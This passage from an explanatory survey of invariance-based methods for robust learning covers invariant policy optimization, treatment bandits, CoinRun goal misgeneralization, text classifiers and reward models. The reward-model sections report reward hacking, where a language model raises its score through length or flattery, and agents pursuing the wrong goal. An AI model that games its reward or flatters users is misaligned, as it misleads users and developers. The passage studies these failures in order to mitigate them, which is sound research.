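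In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied IRM's penalty to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a similar approach, which penalizes critics whose prediction errors aren't invariant across environments. According to the survey, the resulting policies generalize robustly, but IRM's penalty failed on Zhang and colleagues' small task, which is a reason for caution.

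Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated return of a policy. If the model predicts transitions perfectly and its largest reward error is $J_R^\infty$, the bound is $J_R^\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest reward error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1. Because the largest error is taken over all observations, including those in new environments, a low average error in training doesn't guarantee a small bound.

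### One action rule for every environment

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply IRM's constraint directly to actions, without modeling how the world changes. If $V^e$ is the expected return in environment $e$, they solve

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_e V^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} V^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

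Invariant policy optimization (IPO) requires the action rule $\pi$ to be optimal, given the features $\Phi$, in every training environment at once. The algorithm adapts the game between environments from "Invariant Risk Minimization Games" to reinforcement learning. It keeps one policy per environment and updates them in turn, and the agent acts on their average.

The first test was controlling a linear system with a 20-dimensional state. One part of the observation gave the full state in the same form in every environment. The other part, the distractor, was a linear transformation of the state that differed between environments. The table gives the cost in new environments (lower is better). A policy with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1.

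| Method | 2 environments, 1,000 distractor dimensions | 10 environments, 1,000 dimensions | 5 environments, 100 dimensions | 5 environments, 2,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 46.3 ± 2.4 | 94.7 ± 8.2 |
| Pooled training, extra layer | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 79.1 ± 3.4 |
| IPO, raw input | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 59.4 ± 2.2 |
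| IPO, learned $\Phi$ | 71.3 ± 2.1 | 45.3 ± 0.5 | 38.5 ± 0.6 | 62.0 ± 1.6 |

IPO has the lowest cost except with 100 distractor dimensions, where pooled training with an extra layer does better. The constraint alone can't explain IPO's advantage, because a linear policy could recover the state from the distractor. With 1,000 dimensions, each component of the action has 1,000 weights on the distractor and must satisfy 20 equations per environment, which is generally possible for up to 50 environments. Such a policy would be optimal in every training environment but fail in a new one. IPO's turn-taking probably helps by steering training toward policies that rely less on the distractor.

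The other two tests were less conclusive. In a small maze, the agent had to use a key to open a door. After training with red and green keys, its average reward with gray keys was 0.85 ± 0.03 with IPO and 0.80 ± 0.12 with standard training. In the third test, a simulated robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, it succeeded 81.0 ± 12.6% of the time with IPO and 78.2 ± 13.7% with standard training. But with IPO, the robot learned to hook the handle as intended in all five runs, while with standard training it used the outside of the hook in three of five, a technique that works less reliably when friction is high.

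### Choosing treatments when a cause is hidden

A contextual bandit is a simpler problem in which the agent observes some features, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action doesn't affect the next case. A doctor choosing a dose for each new patient is an example. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) ask when invariance helps in such problems. Invariance isn't needed if the observed features include every relevant variable, because the reward then depends on the features and the action in the same way in every environment. The environments differ only by covariate shift, so training on pooled data is optimal.

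Hidden variables change this. In a simplified version of their example, a hidden genetic trait $U$ sets the average reward of two doses, which is $U$ for the first and $-U$ for the second. The doctor sees only a test reading $X \leftarrow \gamma_e U + \text{noise}$, where $\gamma_e$ is 1 in training and −1 in a new hospital. If $U$ and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, giving the first dose when $X$ is positive and the second otherwise earns an average of 0.56 per patient in training and −0.56 in the new hospital. Ignoring the reading earns an average of 0 in both.

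Saengkyongam and colleagues look for policies that use only features with a stable relation to the reward. They prove that, in every environment, the best invariant policy does at least as well as always choosing the same action. It also has the best worst-case reward of all policies under two conditions: every hidden variable affects the reward directly, and in some of the possible environments the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. Both results assume that any relation that is stable in training is stable everywhere.

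Testing for stability is harder than in ordinary ICP because the data reflect an earlier policy. If doctors chose doses using an unstable reading, outcomes can vary between hospitals even among patients with the same stable features. The method resamples the records to imitate a policy that ignores the unstable reading, then tests whether outcomes still vary between hospitals.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested invariant policy learning on data from 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between people. They grouped 21 research centers into four environments meant to approximate continents, and tested on each in turn. The invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environments. They then removed two genetic factors from the data and added a predictor whose relation to those factors changed between environments. This time the invariant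 policy did better in most test environments, though in one of the four the method failed to reject the unstable predictor. The experiment showed that the method can help when a hidden cause matters, but the original data contained no shift that made it necessary.

### CoinRun and the limits of comparing environments

All these methods depend on training environments that expose the spurious feature. Without them, an agent can learn to follow that feature, as happened in CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward only for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles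 skillfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, a policy of getting the coin and a policy of reaching the right end are both optimal and earn the same reward in every level. No penalty that compares environments can therefore favor one over the other, regardless of how many levels there are or how they are grouped. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if a variable is constant in every training environment, an abstraction that includes it can be valid in all of them and fail once the variable changes. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might reduce the problem, but this requires at least some training levels where the coin is not at the right end.

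Training levels that vary the goal's location can make a special penalty unnecessary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A similar maze task, with cheese near one corner as the goal, needed more variety. Agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it could appear across quite a large region.

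*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. If the highest possible return is 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish two goals, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal. In the paper's mazes, standard training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total in two tasks and 1% in a third.

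Their remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's return and the best possible one. This is robust optimization with the best possible return as each level's baseline. Unlike in the original two-hospital example, reweighting can work here, because going to the cheese is optimal in every level and going to the corner is not. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, all the regret-based methods learned to find it, while standard training did not. But in a task with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because it estimated regret poorly. If no training level separates the two goals, regret-based training can succeed only if it can create levels that do, for example by editing existing ones.

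In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead used unrewarded levels with the coin in random places. Their agent first trained with rewards on the usual levels, then explored 50 of the new ones. Their algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one image for each candidate and chose the intended goal, and the agent then trained on that candidate in the new levels. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels.

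| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.4% |
| Agent trained after one human choice | 71.7% |

Standard training barely beats the simple program, which often hits the coin by accident. The new levels revealed that the two goals could differ, and a human chose which one the agent should pursue. The last agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, but the score doesn't show whether it pursued the wrong goal or failed to get past an obstacle. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it finds the two candidate goals or whether it would work on less obvious pairs.

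## Invariance in language models and reward models

IRM has brought only small gains on language tasks. More recent methods sort or rewrite text to create the differences they need between environments. Some reportedly bring larger gains, though much of the benefit can come from the new data rather than the invariance penalty.

### Early tests on text

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In the standard data sets, a negation in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and many shared words often signal implication. A model can therefore score well without comparing what the sentences mean. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on three versions of this task, each more realistic than the last.

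The simplest version replaced each sentence with a single letter and added an extra letter after the second one. The extra letter matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test time, the extra letter always indicated the wrong label. IRM had 100% accuracy and ERM had 0%.

The next version used real sentence pairs and BERT, an early pretrained language model. The researchers prefixed the second sentence with a marker that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

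| Training | Marker right in 80% of test pairs | Right in 33% | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| No markers in training | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

When the marker is never right, IRM recovers less than half of the accuracy that ERM loses. ERM doesn't lose much because the sentences alone can predict the label about 90% of the time, while the marker is right in only 80% of the training pairs.

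For the last version, Dranker and colleagues used shortcuts already in the data. They trained a separate model on only the second sentence of each pair, then used its correct and incorrect predictions to build environments in which the shortcut worked 70% and 90% of the time. On test pairs where the shortcut is misleading, IRM scored 65.1 ± 2.3% and ERM 62.6 ± 1.2%. On pairs without a shortcut, IRM was about two points worse than ERM. Human annotators also disagreed more often about the misleading pairs, so the shortcut isn't the only reason for the low scores. IRM was also tested on two outside datasets built to expose such shortcuts, and did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

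Dranker and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut, the share of examples that contained it and the amount of training data. As the shortcut became stronger, ERM got worse on the misleading pairs, and most IRM runs overtook it. IRM lost its advantage when the shortcut was weak or rare, or when there was little training data. Some IRM runs did little better than guessing, although this failure was visible on the training data.

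*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) adapted the game between environments to predicting missing words. Each environment has its own predictor, which is an output layer on a shared network. The environments take turns in training, and each turn updates that environment's output layer and the shared network.

In one experiment, half the training articles were clean Wikipedia text and half were full web pages, including the HTML. The researchers measured perplexity on clean text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The game lowered perplexity from 4.71 to 4.43 for a small model called DistilBERT and from 3.93 to 3.66 for RoBERTa. In another experiment, they trained on 11 kinds of text and tested on nine others. DistilBERT's perplexity fell from 31.5 to 30.3, but its average score on a set of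 language tasks rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

Peyrard and colleagues also tested their method on gender bias. A model that fills the gap in "___ is the best doctor" may prefer "he" because that is more common in its training text. They made a second environment by swapping all the gendered words in the original text. Ordinary training removed the preference only when the swapped and original texts were about the same size, while training with the game removed it equally well when the swapped text was one tenth the size of the original. The game's alternating turns may account for part of this, since they give both environments equal weight regardless of size.

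Across all their experiments, Peyrard and colleagues estimate that the game beats ordinary training 74% of the time. That rate falls to 63% against a model that has the same averaged output layers but updates all of them at every step, so averaging contributes much of the gain. They note that larger models might behave differently and that they have no rule for choosing environments.

### Reward models that favor length or flattery

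Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, and the reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices from the difference in score:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to choose longer answers, or answers that agreed with them, the reward model may reward length or flattery. The language model can then raise its score by adding length or flattery without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. This also creates a distribution shift, because the new answers may be longer or more flattering than any in the original comparisons.

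Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalize dependence of the reward on an attribute that the user names. They sort the answers into groups by that attribute, such as ranges of length, and minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, and $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The groups serve as environments, and the penalty pushes the distribution of rewards to be the same in each. A second, conditional version applies the penalty separately to the preferred and the rejected answers.

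The difference between these versions matters in their test of flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the correct answer in 80% of pairs and to the wrong answer in the other 20%. An ideal reward model would ignore the phrase and score correct answers highly. But 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it, so the ideal model's rewards are distributed differently in the two groups, and the unconditional penalty penalizes it. Among correct answers alone, the ideal rewards don't depend on the phrase, so the conditional penalty is zero.

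The results fit this reasoning. After training with an ordinary reward model, a language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. But this measure can exaggerate the improvement. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of containing the phrase, only about 22% of prompts would have it in all 50.

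Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review involved one concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews that mention price, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. But on film reviews that mention the relevant concept, it lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. They leave the reason for this trade-off to future work. In another experiment, both penalties reduced differences in how a model treated people of different genders, races and ages.

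This method's main limitation is that someone has to know which attribute is spurious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a 2026 paper, instead separates the reward model's features into causal and non-causal ones. It reports that the resulting rewards depend less on length and flattery than rewards from strong alternatives.

### Changing one attribute at a time

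Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid having to list the spurious attributes. They ask a language model what makes an answer good, such as being factual or relevant, and build two kinds of training pair:

- **Causal pairs:** A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, with as few other changes as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
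- **Neutral pairs:** The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie.

A causal pair only approximates an intervention on a single attribute, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The neutral pairs are meant to correct for this. When neither answer addresses the question, the longer one is no better than the shorter one, so the pair counts as a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when both answers get the same score, which penalizes the reward model for scoring the longer one higher.

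The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also helped when a language model generated several answers and the reward model picked the best. The advantage persisted as the number of answers grew, even though a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusual answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

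Neutral pairs don't guarantee that the reward model ignores length everywhere. A flexible network could learn to ignore length only when the answers are off topic and still favor long answers to the actual question. The causal pairs also depend on how the language model represents quality, so any errors in that representation enter the training data. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between the causal attributes and quality stays the same across annotators, which may not hold for matters of taste.

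### The same problem in four settings

Developers often train a small model on worked solutions written by a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model may learn to solve a problem about money but fail on one about drug doses that has the same logical structure. To address this, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses a large model to write each problem in four versions, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science.

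They compute a separate gradient for each version. For every weight $d$ in the network, they take the average gradient $\bar{g}_d$ and the variance $V_d$ across the four versions, and use

$$\bar{g}_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}$$

for the update. Suppose the four gradients for one weight are all 1, while those for another are 3, 3, −1 and −1. Both average 1, but the variances are 0 and 4. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value they used, the first weight gets the full update and the second gets 14% of it. The AND-mask, by contrast, either updates a weight or leaves it alone.

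The table shows accuracy on new kinds of problems from ARB, a test of advanced reasoning. The last three rows show results for the new method or parts of it.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 |
| IRM | 69.1 |
| V-REx | 69.8 |
| New method, one setting only | 65.8 |
| Four settings, gradients simply averaged | 75.1 |
| Four settings, with the variance rule | 79.4 |

Of the 14.3-point gain over ERM, 10 points come from training on problems in four settings and 4.3 from suppressing conflicting gradients. This supports the view that varied data accounts for most of the improvement, but it also shows that comparing environments can add to it. Each pass through the data takes about twice as long as in standard fine-tuning.

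Cheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to an inflated 89.2% when different versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test data, because the model could partly recognize the structure of problems it had already seen.

### Asking a model what stays the same

Lopez-Paz proposes testing invariance when a model answers a question, without changing how it was trained. The argument starts from the fact that language models learn to produce likely text. If the training data repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model would come to say so. People would reject the claim because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it, however often a single source repeats it. The proposed procedure imitates this check:

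1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that.
4. If they have nothing in common, decline to answer.

Optionally, developers can then train the model on the shared answer. Like XRM, the procedure relies on models to find the environments.

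Self-consistency, a common technique, samples a model's answers to the same question many times and takes a majority vote. The procedure instead changes the context and keeps what the answers share, which may not be the most common answer. For example, suppose a model considers a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. It suggests three different diagnoses but recommends the same blood test each time. A vote on the diagnosis has no winner, while the procedure returns the blood test.

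Lopez-Paz gives a reason this might work where IRM struggled. A classifier outputs a single label, which contains little information about how it was reached, whereas a language model can write out its reasoning. If the model writes that it doesn't recognize a bird but sees water and therefore concludes that it is a waterbird, the spurious feature is visible in the text. When two answers disagree, the model can also look for the step where their reasoning diverges.

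This depends on the written reasoning faithfully reflecting how the model reached its answer. All the perspectives also come from one model, so comparing them can reveal that an answer depends on the question's framing, but not an error that runs through all the training data. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, outside documents or experiments to find such errors. Comparing too many perspectives may also leave only an empty generality. Some correct answers should change with context, such as the legal driving age in different countries, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

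The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Lopez-Paz also suggests using invariance to decide what a model should learn from its users, by keeping patterns that hold across unrelated groups of people. Requiring patterns to hold across different periods instead would discard anything new.

### Whether broad data is enough

The main objection to all these methods is that a large enough data set would make them unnecessary. Each spurious correlation would hold in some of its environments and fail in others, so a model could learn from ordinary training which correlations are spurious. Text also describes causes directly, so a model can learn that the moon causes tides without inferring it from measurements. ERM's record on image benchmarks gives this view some support. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model will always encounter some that its data didn't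 cover.

Another reply is about hidden causes, and it matters most when people use a model to make decisions. Suppose that 80% of people wear shorts and 60% buy ice cream on sunny days, compared with 20% and 10% on other days. Shorts have no effect on purchases. In a town where half the days are sunny, 50% of people in shorts buy ice cream. In a town where a fifth of the days are sunny, only 35% do. A model given neither the weather nor the town as input learns an average of these relations, which is correct only for a town with a particular share of sunny days. Training on more data from the same mix of towns doesn't correct the error in other towns.

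The mistake becomes more serious if a program uses the model to increase sales. In the sunnier town, 50% of people in shorts buy ice cream and 20% of the others do, so the program might hand out shorts. Even if everyone wore them, the share of people buying ice cream would stay at 35%. Held-out data wouldn't reveal this, because the correlation holds until the program starts handing out shorts. Comparing the two towns would at least give a warning, since the relation between shorts and ice cream differs between them.

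Defenders of scale can answer that a language model is trained on text about weather and clothing, and often has clues about where a text comes from, so it may have learned that wearing shorts doesn't cause people to buy ice cream. The disagreement is then about whether the model uses this knowledge when it chooses an action and, if not, whether a modest amount of further training can fix that. Training on the results of the model's own actions would provide direct evidence, but it can be slow, and dangerous if a mistake does serious harm before the model learns from it. Training on human preferences is safer, but the reward model may have learned spurious correlations of its own.
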